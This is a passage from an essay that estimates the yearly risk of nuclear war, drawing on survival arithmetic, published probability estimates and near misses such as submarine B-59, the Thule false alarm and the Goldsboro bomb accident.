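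The Doomsday Clock was set at seventeen minutes to midnight in 1991, as the Cold War ended, which is the furthest from midnight it has ever been. In January 2026 the board of the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists set it at 85 seconds, the closest ever. The board has counted climate change since 2007 and now also considers biological threats and artificial intelligence, so its recent settings can't be compared with those Eugene Rabinowitch chose as the Bulletin's editor. The 2026 setting therefore doesn't show that the present is more dangerous than October 1962. Nobody has ever said what probability a minute stands for, so no event could show a setting to be wrong.

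The public didn't see the Cuban crisis coming either. When Gallup asked whether there was much danger of a world war, 59 percent said yes in 1954, 49 percent in the early summer of 1961 and 37 percent in June 1962, four months before the crisis. Ordinary people couldn't have known what the Soviet government was planning, so their confidence is little evidence of how safe they were.

The fading of fear is weak evidence that the alarm had been false. Half the public wasn't worried in 1946, when hardly anyone doubted the bomb's power, and the protest movement of the early 1960s lost much of its support to another cause. Most Americans in 1951 wrongly expected a world war by 1956, which gives the false alarm reading some support. But if people had gradually learned from that mistake, the share expecting war should have drifted down as the peaceful years went by. Instead it rose from 19 to 53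 percent in two years, then fell by more than half by the spring after the Cuban crisis. People might instead have concluded from that crisis that a nuclear war could start much more easily than they had thought.

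## A single test or a risk that returns every year

Russell did draw that conclusion from Cuba. In *The Last Essay*, an untitled manuscript that he wrote at 95 and dated 1967, he recalled that both sides had been willing to fight. He wrote that the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev lost his nerve just in time and so "allowed the world to live till the next crisis".

On this view the Cuban missile crisis was one danger in a series, whereas the idea of a turning point suggests a single test that people pass or fail, with the danger behind them if they pass. If the risk returns every year, surviving one year doesn't make the next any safer, just as getting home over an icy mountain pass last winter doesn't make the drive safer this winter.

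Russell wavered between treating the danger as a single test and as a risk that returns every year. He wrote that people would face the choice between compromise and extinction "not once, but throughout future ages", which describes a recurring risk. But near the end he added that if peace lasted another ten years it would be possible to hope. Ten peaceful years are no reason for hope if the eleventh is as dangerous as the first, so he must have expected the danger to shrink. He gave some reasons, such as the weakening hostility between communist and non-communist countries. He also called it practically certain that the next serious war would exterminate the human race, and said all competent authorities admitted this. This claim goes well beyond the 1955 manifesto, and many experts disagreed with it.

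### The arithmetic

Let p be the yearly risk, the probability that a nuclear war begins in a given year if none has begun before. If p stays the same, the chance of getting through one year without a nuclear war is 1 − p, through two years (1 − p) × (1 − p), and through n years (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>. 1949 is a sensible year to start counting, because the Soviet test that year made a war with atomic bombs on both sides possible.

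| Yearly risk | Chance of no war in 14 years (1949 to 1963) | Chance of no war in 77 years (1949 to 2026) | Chance of no war in 200 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 99% | 93% | 82% |
| 1% | 87% | 46% | 13% |
| 2% | 75% | 21% | 2% |
| 5% | 49% | 2% | less than 0.01% |

If the risk of nuclear war had been 5 percent a year from 1949, the world would still have had about an even chance of reaching the test ban treaty of 1963 without one. Someone who thought in 1949 that there was an even chance of war within ten years was assuming a yearly risk of nearly 7 percent. At that rate, fourteen years of peace still had a 38 percent chance. The peace up to 1963 is therefore very little evidence against that estimate, but it is much better evidence against Urey's view that war was inevitable once the Soviet Union could make bombs.

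Seventy-seven years of peace are more informative. If the risk had been 5 percent a year throughout, the chance of getting this far would have been about 1 in 50. But a risk of 1 percent a year fits the record quite well, and a risk of 0.1 percent fits it only twice as well. The average wait for a war would be a hundred years at the higher of these two rates and a thousand at the lower. The record is only weak evidence for choosing between them, even if survivors are entitled to treat their own survival as ordinary evidence.

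### A few dangerous weeks

The yearly risk can't really have been constant, because it depends on whether governments are in a confrontation, how quickly their missiles arrive, how reliable their warning systems are, and who is in charge. The chance of peace over the whole period is therefore (1 − p<sub>1</sub>) × (1 − p<sub>2</sub>) × …, where each p is the risk in one year, and a single bad year can lower it more than decades of quiet ones.

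Lundgren (2013), in *What Are the Odds?*, reports two estimates by participants in the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962. President Kennedy put the chance of war between one in three and one in two, while his national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, put it at 1 percent. If the true chance was one in three, the crisis reduced the odds of survival as much as 81 years at an annual risk of half a percent would, compared with two years if Bundy was right.

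Lundgren's own figure for the crisis is about 14 percent. If the risk in each of the other 76 years was 0.2 percent, a number chosen only for illustration, the total chance of a war between 1949 and 2026 is 26 percent. About half of that risk falls within the few weeks of the crisis. The average is nearly 0.4 percent a year, so anyone who judged the danger from an ordinary year would have underestimated it by about half.

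The contrast between a single test and a yearly risk is therefore less sharp than it seems. The danger may consist mostly of tests, but they keep coming at irregular intervals. An average rate is still the right way to estimate future risk, because nobody knows when the next crisis will be.

People who are unsure of the yearly risk p and apply the formula to their best guess will make the distant future look worse than their own beliefs imply. Suppose the risk is constant and equally likely to be 0.1 percent or 2 percent. The chance of a century without war is 90 percent in the first case and 13 percent in the second, so the overall chance is the average of the two, about 52 percent. Applying the formula to the average risk, 1.05 percent, gives only 35 percent.

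### How people have estimated the risk

Williams, Karger and colleagues (2024), in *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?*, ask nuclear experts for percentages because verbal estimates can be misunderstood. They give an example from 1961, when the American Joint Chiefs of Staff gave the Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba a 30 percent chance of success but told Kennedy it had "a fair chance", which he reportedly took to mean that the odds were good. However, published estimates of nuclear risk are for different events, so they can seem to conflict when they don't.

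In 2008, Martin Hellman, an engineer at Stanford University, looked for studies of how often deterrence would fail and found none. So he made his own estimate with a method that safety engineers use for nuclear power stations. They break an accident into a chain of smaller failures, estimate the probability of each, and multiply the probabilities.

Hellman considered only crises involving Cuba. He found three events in about fifty years that could have started one: the American missiles deployed in Turkey from 1961, a threat in the 1980s to blockade Cuba again, and a plan to put missile defences in eastern Europe. That is a rate of 6 percent a year. *Chance of nuclear war is greater than you think* (2009), an article about his work, gives two further probabilities: one in three that such an event leads to a major crisis, and 10 to 50 percent that a major crisis leads to the use of a nuclear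 weapon. Multiplying the rate by both probabilities gives a risk of 0.2 to 1 percent a year that somebody uses a nuclear weapon.

His range for a full-scale nuclear war is lower, 0.02 to 0.5 percent a year, with the top 25 times the bottom. This fits a further chance of 10 to 50 percent that the first use of a nuclear weapon leads to full-scale war. The one in three presumably comes from the fact that only Cuba, of the three events, became a major crisis, so it depends on a single case. Hellman was frank about how rough this was. In a book chapter on the method, he points out that a cooling pump either works or doesn't, whereas crises vary in seriousness and it is hard to say which of two was worse. He thinks an estimate that is wrong by a factor of ten or even a hundred can still be useful. That seems right if the question is whether the danger is closer to one in a hundred or one in a hundred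 million.

Lundgren used Bayesian statistics. For the Cuban crisis, he gave Kennedy's and Bundy's estimates equal weight, which made his prior 21 percent. He assumed that a deliberate war would have needed a major provocation, such as an American invasion of Cuba, and that half of such provocations would have led to nuclear war. Since no invasion took place, he cut the figure to 11.5 percent. The other crises of the Cold War also ended without one, so he cut it again to 7.5 percent. Adding the risk that somebody would mistake an accident for an attack during the crisis raised it to 14 percent.

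For the whole Cold War, which he counts as 44 years, he estimated a 44 percent chance of nuclear war from crises and accidents, or 1.3 percent a year. His higher estimate of 61 percent, or 2.1 percent a year, also accounts for crises that could have happened but didn't, and for a third world war that began with conventional weapons.

These results are quite fragile. When Lundgren halved or doubled each of his seven main assumptions, choosing whichever change lowered the risk, the estimate fell from 44 percent to 7 percent. When he changed them all the other way, it rose to 91 percent. More than half of the portion of the estimate due to accidents depends on how one interprets a single false alarm in 1983. Averaging the opinions of a terrified president and a calmer adviser is a reasonable way to begin, but there is no obvious reason why the truth should lie halfway between them.

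Barrett, Baum and Hostetler (2013), in *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War*, estimated a narrower risk, that the United States or Russia would launch nuclear weapons in response to a false alarm. They left out deliberate attacks. They followed the steps of the American warning system. When one sensor picks up a possible missile, officers hold a conference to check it. If a different kind of sensor seems to confirm the signal, they hold a more serious conference, and if they are confident enough, they call the president. From 1977 to 1983, officers held 43 to 255 of the lowest-level conferences a year. They held none of the more serious kind in four of those years and two in each of the other three.

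They used these records and a series of guesses about what leaders would do to calculate an average risk of 2 percent a year and a median of 0.9 percent, with a 90 percent interval of 0.02 to 7 percent. When they assumed that leaders would believe a false alarm only during a crisis between the two countries, the average fell to 1 percent. Crises in the model are rare and last 13 to 30 days, which averages about 14 hours a year, so roughly half of the average risk comes from less than 0.2 percent of the time.

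Part of the high average may reflect a lack of data. No leader has ever launched missiles because of a false alarm, so Barrett and his colleagues had to estimate a probability from zero cases. They started by treating every value from 0 to 100 percent as equally likely, then updated on the alarms that hadn't led to a launch. After n such alarms, the average estimate is 1/(n + 2), so ten serious alarms would give 1 in 12, however sensible the people in charge had been. They concede that some of their inputs are probably too high, though they also left out many ways the system could fail.

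In a 2024 Forecasting Research Institute survey, Williams and colleagues asked 110 nuclear experts, 41 superforecasters (people with excellent records in forecasting tournaments) and members of the public how likely nuclear weapons were to kill more than 10 million people within a five-year period by 2045. The median estimate was 5 percent among experts, 1 percent among superforecasters and 10 percent among the public.

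Both groups wrote thousands of words to justify their answers, so these aren't casual guesses. But superforecasters have mostly proved their skill on questions that resolve within six months, and nobody knows how well that skill carries over to a question about 2045. Most of the experts lived in the United States or western Europe, and very few came from East Asia, eastern Europe or the Middle East.

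| Estimate | What it is the probability of | Risk per year |
|---|---|---|
| Hellman | Full-scale nuclear war that begins with a crisis over Cuba | 0.02 to 0.5% |
| Lundgren | Nuclear war from a crisis or an accident during the Cold War | 1.3% |
| Barrett and colleagues | American or Russian launch in response to a false alarm | 2% (median 0.9%) |
| Williams and colleagues, experts | More than 10 million deaths from nuclear weapons by 2045 | about 0.25% |
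| Williams and colleagues, superforecasters | The same | about 0.05% |

The estimates differ partly because the questions were worded differently. In 2005 the American senator Richard Lugar surveyed 79 security experts on the likelihood of a nuclear attack of any kind, anywhere in the world, within ten years. The median answer was 20 percent, or 2.2 percent a year, but most of the experts were thinking of terrorists with one bomb. No attack occurred, but a 20 percent forecast implies an 80 percent chance of that outcome.

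The models are also less independent of each other than they appear. Barrett and colleagues took their frequency of crises from Hellman, whose work is also where Lundgren found the odds given by Kennedy and Bundy. The modelers mostly got higher numbers than people asked for a forecast, and they also had more reason to think the subject was neglected. A yearly risk of between 0.1 and 1 percent for a war that kills tens of millions seems a fair reading of these estimates, but it would not be very surprising if the true figure were outside that range.

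### The danger in late 2026

The United States and Russia each have more than 5,000 nuclear warheads and China has more than 600, according to the Associated Press's *Trump raised a potential nuclear deal between the U.S., Russia and China* (2026). Together they have far fewer than the total of more than 50,000 in 1980, but still several times what the two superpowers had in 1955, when Russell and his co-signatories thought a war might end the human race.

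New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, expired in February 2026, leaving the two largest arsenals without any cap for the first time in more than fifty years. Russia had offered to keep to the limits for another year, but President Trump did not respond (Gulf Today, *Xi and Putin condemn America's irresponsible N-policy at summit*, 2026). Some American politicians argued that an extension would have made it harder to answer China's build-up. *(Just Like) New START is Over* (Lewis and Stein, 2026) mentions reports of a handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months. By the end of September those six months had passed, and a Kremlin spokesman complained that talks on a replacement should have begun "yesterday" (DeCamp, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’*, 2026).

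Diplomats have had no more success with the Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which most countries promise not to acquire nuclear weapons. Its members meet every few years to review it, and the May 2026 conference ended in deadlock over Iran. *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper* (Goodman, 2026) notes that the previous two conferences, in 2015 and 2022, had also broken down over a single regional dispute. Six months later, *The fault lines that persist six months on* (Khotcholava, 2026), an analysis for the United Nations' disarmament research institute, found the members still divided over disarmament, the spread of weapons and the peaceful uses of nuclear energy.

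Governments may also resume nuclear testing. In autumn 2025 Trump told the Department of War to test nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries. Lewis and Stein (2025), in *A Return to Nuclear Testing*, were unsure what he meant, since a different department tests the warheads and some people thought he was talking about missiles. Russia made a similar threat. Trump has accused Russia and China of testing in secret, which both deny. Lederer (2026), in *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty*, quotes the UN's disarmament chief as warning that any new test could lead other countries to test in response. American engineers have since set off conventional explosives in a tunnel to learn how to recognise a muffled nuclear test. Trevithick (2026), in *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally*, connects this experiment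 with the suspicions about China.

Meanwhile two nuclear powers are at war, Russia with Ukraine and the United States with Iran. On 19 November 2026 Trump, Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin met in Shenzhen, China, for their countries' first three-way summit. *Trump, Xi and Putin end historic summit* (The Straits Times, 2026) quotes Xi as saying before the meeting that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought". The three leaders repeated the principle in a joint statement and promised to talk about reducing nuclear risks. But an analyst in Cole's *Winners and Losers From Trump, Xi and Putin’s Summit* (2026) points out that China did not commit to three-way negotiations on nuclear weapons.

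It's not obvious how much these events change the yearly risk. Williams and colleagues asked about comparable ones. Fighting between Russia and NATO would triple the median respondent's estimate of the chance of a catastrophe. A Chinese invasion of Taiwan would roughly double the median expert's estimate, and an Iranian bomb would raise it by half. A summit between rivals would make no difference, which suggests that Shenzhen would not have reassured these forecasters much. The more worried ones often mentioned wars involving nuclear powers and the decline of arms control, and both have worsened since the 2024 survey. If the institute repeated its survey today, the experts would probably give a figure above 5 percent.

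The end of New START may matter less than it sounds. A cap on warheads limits the damage a war could do more directly than it limits the chance of war, and the United States and Russia already have enough weapons to destroy each other. The treaty's end is more worrying as a sign of how little the two governments now agree on.

### When a yearly risk makes a generation special

If the yearly risk of nuclear war never changes, no generation is decisive. At 1 percent a year, every 25-year period has a 22 percent chance of containing the first nuclear war, provided none has happened before it. The average wait for a war is 100 years. If people removed the risk completely for one year, the average wait would become 101 years. Their grandchildren could add the same extra year with the same effort.

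The result is very different if the risk later disappears. Suppose the chance of war was 1 percent a year for the fourteen years from 1949 to 1963 and zero afterward. The total chance of war would then be 13 percent. Anyone who removed that risk would have protected every later century as well, so the people in Sagan's time of perils are so important only if that time ends.

The yearly risk doesn't have to reach zero for humanity to have a good chance of never fighting a nuclear war. Strachey called deterrence a stay of execution, and Russell wrote in 1967 that some such end was inevitable if the great powers kept to their policies. They were right if the risk is constant, because with a yearly risk p, the chance of avoiding war for n years is (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>, which approaches zero as n grows. But if the risk starts at 1 percent a year and halves every ten years, the chance that a war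 ever happens is only about 14 percent. Russell's hope for ten more years of peace makes sense if he was imagining a decline like this.

There is no good evidence that the risk fell steadily after 1963. In Lundgren's model, about 60 percent of the danger from accidents during the Cold War comes after 1976, when he assumes that both sides had begun preparing to launch on warning of an attack, before the enemy's missiles landed. He estimates that in those years a crisis like the Cuban one would have had a 37 percent chance of ending in nuclear war, compared with 14 percent in 1962. No such crisis happened then, so crises may have become rarer but more dangerous. The forecasters' figures for the present are lower than Lundgren's for the Cold War, but they refer to a different event, so they can't show that the danger has declined.

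The early years could also have been special because people then had the best chance to reduce the risk for everyone who came later. If an agreement in the 1940s had permanently cut the annual risk from 1 percent to half a percent, the chance of reaching 2026 without a war would have been 68 percent rather than 46. However, every generation has this advantage over the next. 1946 was exceptional in this respect only if Einstein and Szilard were right that control was more achievable then, with one nuclear power and about nine bombs, than it would ever be again. Brodie suspected that governments would agree more readily once they could negotiate as equals. If he was right, the best opportunity came later.

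## What near misses show about the odds

No two nuclear powers have fought a nuclear war, so anyone who estimates the yearly risk has to rely partly on occasions when one might have started. The estimates by Lundgren and by Barrett and his colleagues both depend heavily on such near misses.

A near miss is an event that could have led to nuclear use but did not. This definition is too broad by itself, since almost any quarrel between nuclear powers would fit it. To judge how near a miss was, we can apply Hellman's method to the steps remaining between the event and nuclear use. We estimate how likely each step was if the earlier ones had happened, then multiply the estimates. If four steps remained and each had a 1 in 2 chance, the chance of nuclear use was 1 in 16. If each had a 1 in 10 chance, it was 1 in 10,000. People who write about close calls usually describe what happened in detail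 but say little about the remaining steps, where most of the uncertainty lies.

### Two spy planes over the wrong places

The Cuban missile crisis began on 16 October 1962, when President Kennedy learned that American U-2 spy planes had photographed Soviet nuclear missiles in Cuba. He announced a naval blockade on 22 October and prepared for an invasion in case the blockade failed. In *Driving Toward Nuclear War*, the sociologist Glaeser (2025) examines how Kennedy and the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, lost control of some of their forces, especially on 27 October.

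That day a Soviet battery shot down a U-2 over Cuba. The Soviet commander on the island, General Issa Pliyev, had told his officers not to fire without his explicit confirmation, but he was ill and they couldn't reach him, so his deputies gave the order. Many of Kennedy's advisers thought the attack was a deliberate escalation by Moscow, and some urged him to bomb the battery, but he decided not to retaliate.

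A little later another U-2, which was collecting air samples near the North Pole to monitor Soviet nuclear tests, strayed into Soviet airspace. Soviet fighters took off to intercept it, and American fighters armed with nuclear air-to-air missiles took off to protect it once it left. None of the pilots fired, but Soviet leaders could have mistaken the flight for a last reconnaissance before an attack.

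Neither incident alone came close to causing nuclear use, because several people would still have had to make bad decisions. But each incident weakened a protection that both governments relied on. Kennedy and Khrushchev wanted to avoid war, and each could have reassured the other by acting cautiously. As Glaeser points out, each assumed that the other controlled his own forces, so a local blunder could look like the other leader's decision to fight.

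### The submarine B-59

The best-known near miss of the crisis happened that evening. Four Soviet submarines had sailed for Cuba, each with one nuclear torpedo about as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb. The Americans didn't know about these torpedoes, and their destroyers dropped practice depth charges, explosives the size of hand grenades, to signal the submarines to surface. Washington had sent Moscow an explanation of the signals, but it probably never reached the crews.

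In *Recollections of Vadim Orlov*, the leader of B-59's radio-intercept team describes the hours before the submarine surfaced. The temperature was 45 to 50°C, men were fainting, and the explosions felt to him like being inside a metal barrel that somebody was hitting with a sledgehammer. The captain, Valentin Savitsky, couldn't contact headquarters. He shouted that the war might already have started and ordered an officer to ready the nuclear torpedo. Then he calmed down, consulted the political officer and Vasili Arkhipov, the submarine brigade's chief of staff, and decided to surface.

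Ryurik Ketov, who commanded another of the four submarines, gave a different version in 2012. The National Security Archive (2022), a research group that gets governments to release secret documents, published it with the other accounts. In Ketov's version, B-59 had already surfaced when American planes and searchlights startled Savitsky, who called for an urgent dive and for the nuclear torpedo. A signalling officer and his equipment blocked the narrow stairway, so Savitsky couldn't get down quickly. Arkhipov, still on the conning tower, saw that the Americans were signalling rather than attacking, and called him back. The order never reached the officer in charge of the torpedo.

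As far as anyone knows, Arkhipov spoke publicly about that night only once, in Moscow, in *Presentation at the Conference on the Cuban Missile Crisis* (Arkhipov, 1997). He said that an aircraft had fired more than 300 shells past the submarine, and that a commander might have dived by instinct and concluded that he was at war. But the searchlights had blinded Savitsky so badly that he couldn't give any orders, and by the time he could see again, it was clear that the plane was firing past them. Arkhipov didn't mention any part he had played. He had a reason to play the incident down, since he thought the journalist who had revealed it wanted to disgrace Soviet officers.

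When Burr and Blanton first collected the documents in *U.S. and Soviet Naval Encounters During the Cuban Missile Crisis* (2002), they reported that the other submarine commanders didn't believe Savitsky would have given such an order. Ketov was one of those commanders, so either he changed his mind or the editors' summary was too sweeping. But Ketov wasn't aboard B-59, and Orlov didn't see what happened on the conning tower.

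Savitsky probably did call for the torpedo, and Arkhipov probably helped to calm him. In the popular version, three officers had to agree to launch and Arkhipov alone refused, but none of these accounts describes a vote. It is unclear whether Savitsky's crew would have obeyed him. On another of the submarines, B-130, Captain Nikolai Shumkov ordered his torpedoes prepared, apparently to impress the political officer. The officer guarding the nuclear torpedo replied that nobody could arm it without permission from headquarters. Shumkov told his subordinates that he did not intend to use it, because "we would go up with it if we did".

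At least three steps remained between B-59 and a nuclear exchange. The order had to reach the torpedo officer, the crew had to arm and fire the weapon, and the Americans had to respond with nuclear weapons. A nuclear response was quite likely. American aircraft carriers in the area had nuclear depth charges, and Robert McNamara, Kennedy's defense secretary, said thirty years later that nobody should believe the United States would have held back. A nuclear exchange at sea might still have stopped short of an attack on cities. Orlov thought the greater danger was an accident, with exhausted men handling weapons on a submarine that was breaking down.

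### The warheads that the Americans missed

An invasion of Cuba would probably have been much more dangerous than the encounter with B-59. The National Security Archive (2013) counts 98 tactical nuclear warheads on the island, meant for use on or near a battlefield. Eighty were for cruise missiles with a range of 111 miles, twelve were for short-range rockets, and six were aircraft bombs. American analysts saw the cruise missiles in photographs but thought they were ordinary coastal defence weapons. McNamara learned about the tactical warheads at a conference in Havana in 1992.

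Historians disagree about whether Soviet officers in Cuba could have used these warheads without asking Moscow. In September 1962 the defence ministry drafted an order allowing this if the Americans attacked and the officers had lost contact with Moscow, but the minister never signed it. Anatoly Gribkov, who helped plan the operation, said the commanders had received the same instructions orally. On 27 October Moscow sent Pliyev a cable strictly forbidding him to use nuclear weapons without orders. The National Security Archive takes this as indirect evidence that the commanders had believed they could, and thinks they would almost certainly have used them against an invading army.

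Kramer (1995), in *The "Lessons" of the Cuban Missile Crisis for Warsaw Pact Nuclear Operations*, argues instead that Pliyev never had this authority and that his troops kept the warheads apart from the missiles. A cable of 22 October gives Kramer some support, because it told Pliyev to prepare to repel an invasion but specifically excluded the nuclear warheads. The cable of 27 October can also be read as a safeguard working, because the Soviet government noticed a danger and forbade it. But nothing physically stopped the officers from firing, and an invasion would have begun with days of heavy bombing, which could easily have cut them off from Moscow.

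This could have happened only if Khrushchev had first refused to remove the missiles. Glaeser thinks Kennedy would then probably have invaded. With made-up odds of one in five that Khrushchev refused, one in two that Kennedy then invaded, and one in two that somebody then fired a nuclear weapon, the chance of nuclear use would be 1 in 20.

There is good evidence that Khrushchev was unlikely to refuse. Both he and Kennedy were looking for a way out. Khrushchev turned ships back from the blockade line and offered to withdraw the missiles if the Americans promised not to invade Cuba. Kennedy secretly agreed to remove American missiles from Turkey as well. When Kennedy's advisers discussed signalling to the submarines with depth charges, his brother Robert saw him close his fist and thought he was more worried in those minutes than at any other time.

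Still, Kennedy thought the chance of war was at least one in three. Stigler (2016), in *The Danger of False Peril*, doubts the threat was that serious but finds it sobering that a president would start a confrontation while believing it was. A leader can want to avoid war and still accept an alarming risk of it.

The danger also lasted longer than the public knew. The Soviet government at first planned to leave the tactical weapons in Cuba and eventually hand them over to Fidel Castro's army. Its envoy, Anastas Mikoyan, spent November arguing with Castro and decided that Castro was too unpredictable to have them. He told Castro that a Soviet law forbade the transfer, though he had probably invented the law. The warheads left on 1 December, and American intelligence never noticed them.

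### The moon over Greenland

In 1960 the United States was building three large radar stations to detect Soviet missiles coming over the Arctic. The first was at Thule in Greenland. According to an official history, ADC's *History of BMEWS 1957-1964*, the network was supposed to give commanders at least 15 minutes' warning.

On 5 October 1960, the American command centre received signals from Thule indicating a massive Soviet attack with 99.9 percent certainty, according to Wright's *The Moon and Nuclear War* (2015). The radar had picked up the moon. A later newspaper report, *4-Minute Nightmare False Signal Hints Attack, Sends U.S. Bombers to Runways*, mentions only one missile, so it's not clear how frightening the signal looked to the people who received it.

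That report was mainly about another false alarm, on 24 November 1961, when a communications failure made it seem for four minutes that the United States might be under attack. Nuclear-armed bombers rushed to their runways. General Thomas Power, who commanded them, suspected a fault and didn't alert the president. If Power had sent the bombers up, they would have turned back unless they received a further order, and officials would have had about two hours to look for other signs of an attack.

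In both cases many steps remained, and the later ones were unlikely. An early false alarm could start a mobilisation, but it could hardly start a war unless many people kept believing it for hours. Missiles later removed much of this protection because nobody can recall them and an attack takes half an hour or less, so the same error would have been more dangerous in 1980 than in 1960.

### Two bombs in North Carolina

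In January 1961 a B-52 bomber broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and dropped two hydrogen bombs. Engineers at Sandia, the laboratory responsible for much of the bombs' safety equipment, worked out what had happened inside each bomb. The National Security Archive's *New Details on the 1961 Goldsboro Nuclear Accident* (2014) describes their report.

The crew had left both bombs switched to "safe". But as the plane came apart, it pulled out the safety pins, which a person normally had to remove. The first bomb started its arming sequence and landed intact. Its Arm/Safe switch stayed in the safe position and prevented a nuclear explosion. The second bomb fell without a working parachute, so a timer never started its high-voltage battery. When it hit the ground, the shock turned the indicator on its switch to "armed" but also broke the contacts needed for the bomb to explode.

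In a later memo quoted by Arms Control Wonk (2013), Sandia safety expert Parker Jones wrote that three of the first bomb's four safety devices had failed and that "one simple, dynamo-technology, low voltage switch" had prevented a catastrophe. That switch worked as intended, but the same kind of switch failed in other incidents, and the second bomb shows that a crash could turn it to the wrong setting.

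The more serious problem was how officials had calculated the risk. In 1958 the Joint Chiefs of Staff called the danger of an accidental explosion negligible, partly because setting off a bomb required four separate controls. In a plane crash, one violent jolt can defeat several of these safeguards at once, so their failures aren't independent. If they were independent, and each safeguard failed one time in a hundred, all four would fail together only once in 100 million times.

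The Goldsboro accident came close to causing a nuclear explosion, but much less close to causing a nuclear war. An explosion in North Carolina would have started a war only if American leaders had mistaken it for a Soviet attack and retaliated before discovering that one of their own bombers was missing. Sandia's experts had worried about such a mistake in 1959, and it would have been much more likely during a crisis like the one over Cuba.

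### Luck or safeguards

In 1962, an article in New Left Review described two schools of opinion about such incidents. One trusted the military's "fail-safe" methods. The other pointed to 50 known weapons failures and doubted that anyone could keep an enormous arsenal for twenty years without an accidental explosion. No accidental nuclear explosion has occurred in the more than sixty years since.

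The political scientist Scott Sagan is the best-known member of the worried school today. Kenneth Waltz, another political scientist, argued that deterrence makes the probability of nuclear war almost zero. Sagan replied that wars can also start through accidents, false alarms and unintended escalation (Baum, de Neufville and Barrett, 2018, *A Model For The Probability Of Nuclear War*). In his 1993 book *The Limits of Safety*, he argued that complicated systems fail in ways their designers don't foresee, and that extra safety devices can make things worse by adding complexity. The bombs at Goldsboro fit this argument well, because the cords that pulled out their safety pins were part of the system for controlling the bombs. Engineers were already planning to remove the cords.

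In *Power, luck, and scholarly responsibility at the end of the world(s)*, Pelopidas (2020) tries to define luck more precisely. On his view, people were lucky if something other than the controls, or even a failure of the controls, prevented an explosion. A blocked stairway on B-59 would be an example. *Too Close for Comfort* (Lewis, Williams and colleagues, 2014), which Pelopidas helped to write, discusses thirteen cases of near nuclear use and concludes that individuals often prevented disaster by departing from their instructions.

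Tertrais (2017), in *"On the Brink"—Really?*, looked at 37 alleged nuclear crises and 12 technical incidents and reached the opposite conclusion. He rates them from "not-so-close" to "very distant" and finds that the people in charge of the weapons were nearly always careful. The historian Gavin (2020), in *How Dangerous?*, thinks there has arguably been no real threat of a hydrogen-bomb war since the Cuban missile crisis. The cases from 1960 and 1961 mostly support the sceptics, because General Power doubted the alarm, the bombers needed another order, and the safety switch worked.

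Much of the disagreement is about whether to count human judgement as a safeguard. If almost any experienced officer in Arkhipov's place would have calmed Savitsky, the Soviet navy had a fairly reliable, though unwritten, protection. If only half would have, the world was lucky. The Americans forced two other submarines to the surface during the crisis, and neither used its nuclear torpedo. This is some evidence for restraint, but three cases are far too few to distinguish a reliable protection from one that fails one time in ten.

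Tertrais seems right about most of the technical incidents, but "not-so-close" understates the danger of the Cuban crisis. The Americans were preparing to invade Cuba without knowing that it had nearly a hundred tactical nuclear weapons, so they could not rely on good judgement to protect them from those weapons.

A long record without a disaster can also mislead the people in charge. In the mid-1970s Sandia's experts found that they couldn't say how likely some American weapons were to explode in an accident. Officials decided to study the weapons further and improve them gradually, because no accidental nuclear explosion had happened so far. The experts were right to find this disturbing, since a few decades without an explosion can't show that the risk meets the official target of no more than one in a million a year.

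### From near misses to a yearly risk

The yearly risk of nuclear war from near misses is the average number of near misses a year multiplied by the chance that one leads to nuclear war. Suppose there is one every five years, or 0.2 a year. If each has a 1 percent chance of escalating, the yearly risk is 0.2 × 0.01, or 0.2 percent. If each has a 10 percent chance, the risk is 2 percent. These inputs are illustrative. The thirteen cases that Lewis and colleagues discuss average about one every five years between 1945 and 2014, but four of them happened in the autumn of 1962, so the rate was not steady.

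The chance that a near miss will escalate is much harder to estimate than the rate of near misses, and an average can hide large differences between them. *How to Think About Nuclear Crises* (2019) argues that crises differ in how strongly they tempt a government to use nuclear weapons first and in how well leaders can control escalation. A false alarm caused by the moon rising over Greenland shouldn't be averaged with an invasion of Cuba.

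The rate of near misses and the chance of escalation also have to refer to the same kind of event. Baum and colleagues list 60 incidents, many of them minor, and don't rate how close each came to war, because experts disagree. Combining the number of incidents on this list with a 10 percent chance of escalation, taken from B-59, would give a risk of more than 8 percent a year. With that chance of escalation, the probability that none of the 60 incidents led to war would be only about 1 in 500. A broader definition of a near miss raises the rate but should also lower the chance of escalation.

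That no near miss has escalated is evidence about the chance that one would start a war. At one every five years, there have been about fifteen since 1949. The chance of getting through all fifteen without a war was 21 percent if each had a 10 percent chance of starting one, and 86 percent if each had a 1 percent chance. The record therefore favours the lower figure by about four to one. This is the best statistical argument for the safeguards, at least if survivors can treat their survival as ordinary evidence, but it is far too weak to show that the chance is negligible.

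### Why one list can support opposite conclusions

Learning about these incidents can reasonably make someone more or less worried, depending on what they expected. For example, two officers in 1949 might both think that one near miss in ten would lead to war. The one who expects a near miss once a century would put the risk of war at 0.1 percent a year, while the one who expects a near miss every year would put it at 10 percent.

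Both officers then see fifteen near misses and no war in 77 years, and they adopt the observed rate of about 0.2 near misses a year. They also lower their estimate of the chance that a near miss leads to war. If they had been as confident in their original one in ten as if they had already seen ten near misses, one of which led to war, then fifteen more without a war lower the estimate to one in twenty-five. Both officers now think the risk of war is about 0.8 percent a year. The same events have raised the first officer's estimate eightfold and cut the second's by more than nine tenths.

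Different prior expectations may explain some of the disagreement between the two schools. The Joint Chiefs had expected almost no accidents, so Goldsboro should have alarmed them. Urey had thought war was inevitable once the Soviet Union had the bomb, so he should have been encouraged that two frightened governments could get through the Cuban crisis without going to war.

Some near misses are surely still secret. Soviet commanders kept the B-59 incident largely secret for decades, and outsiders know little about what has happened in China or North Korea. Counting such incidents would raise the estimated rate of near misses but lower the estimated chance that any one escalates, because none of them led to war either. If the officers learned of fifteen more, their rate of near misses would double, but their chance of escalation would fall to one in forty, so the yearly risk would rise only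 from about 0.8 to 1 percent.

The details of a near miss can matter much more than the number of near misses. An alarm that officers dismiss at the first of several checks, as they did in November 1961, is mildly reassuring. Clear proof that a crew had armed a nuclear torpedo and that only a mechanical fault prevented its launch would be much more worrying than another dozen such alarms.

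## Whether survivors can learn from having survived

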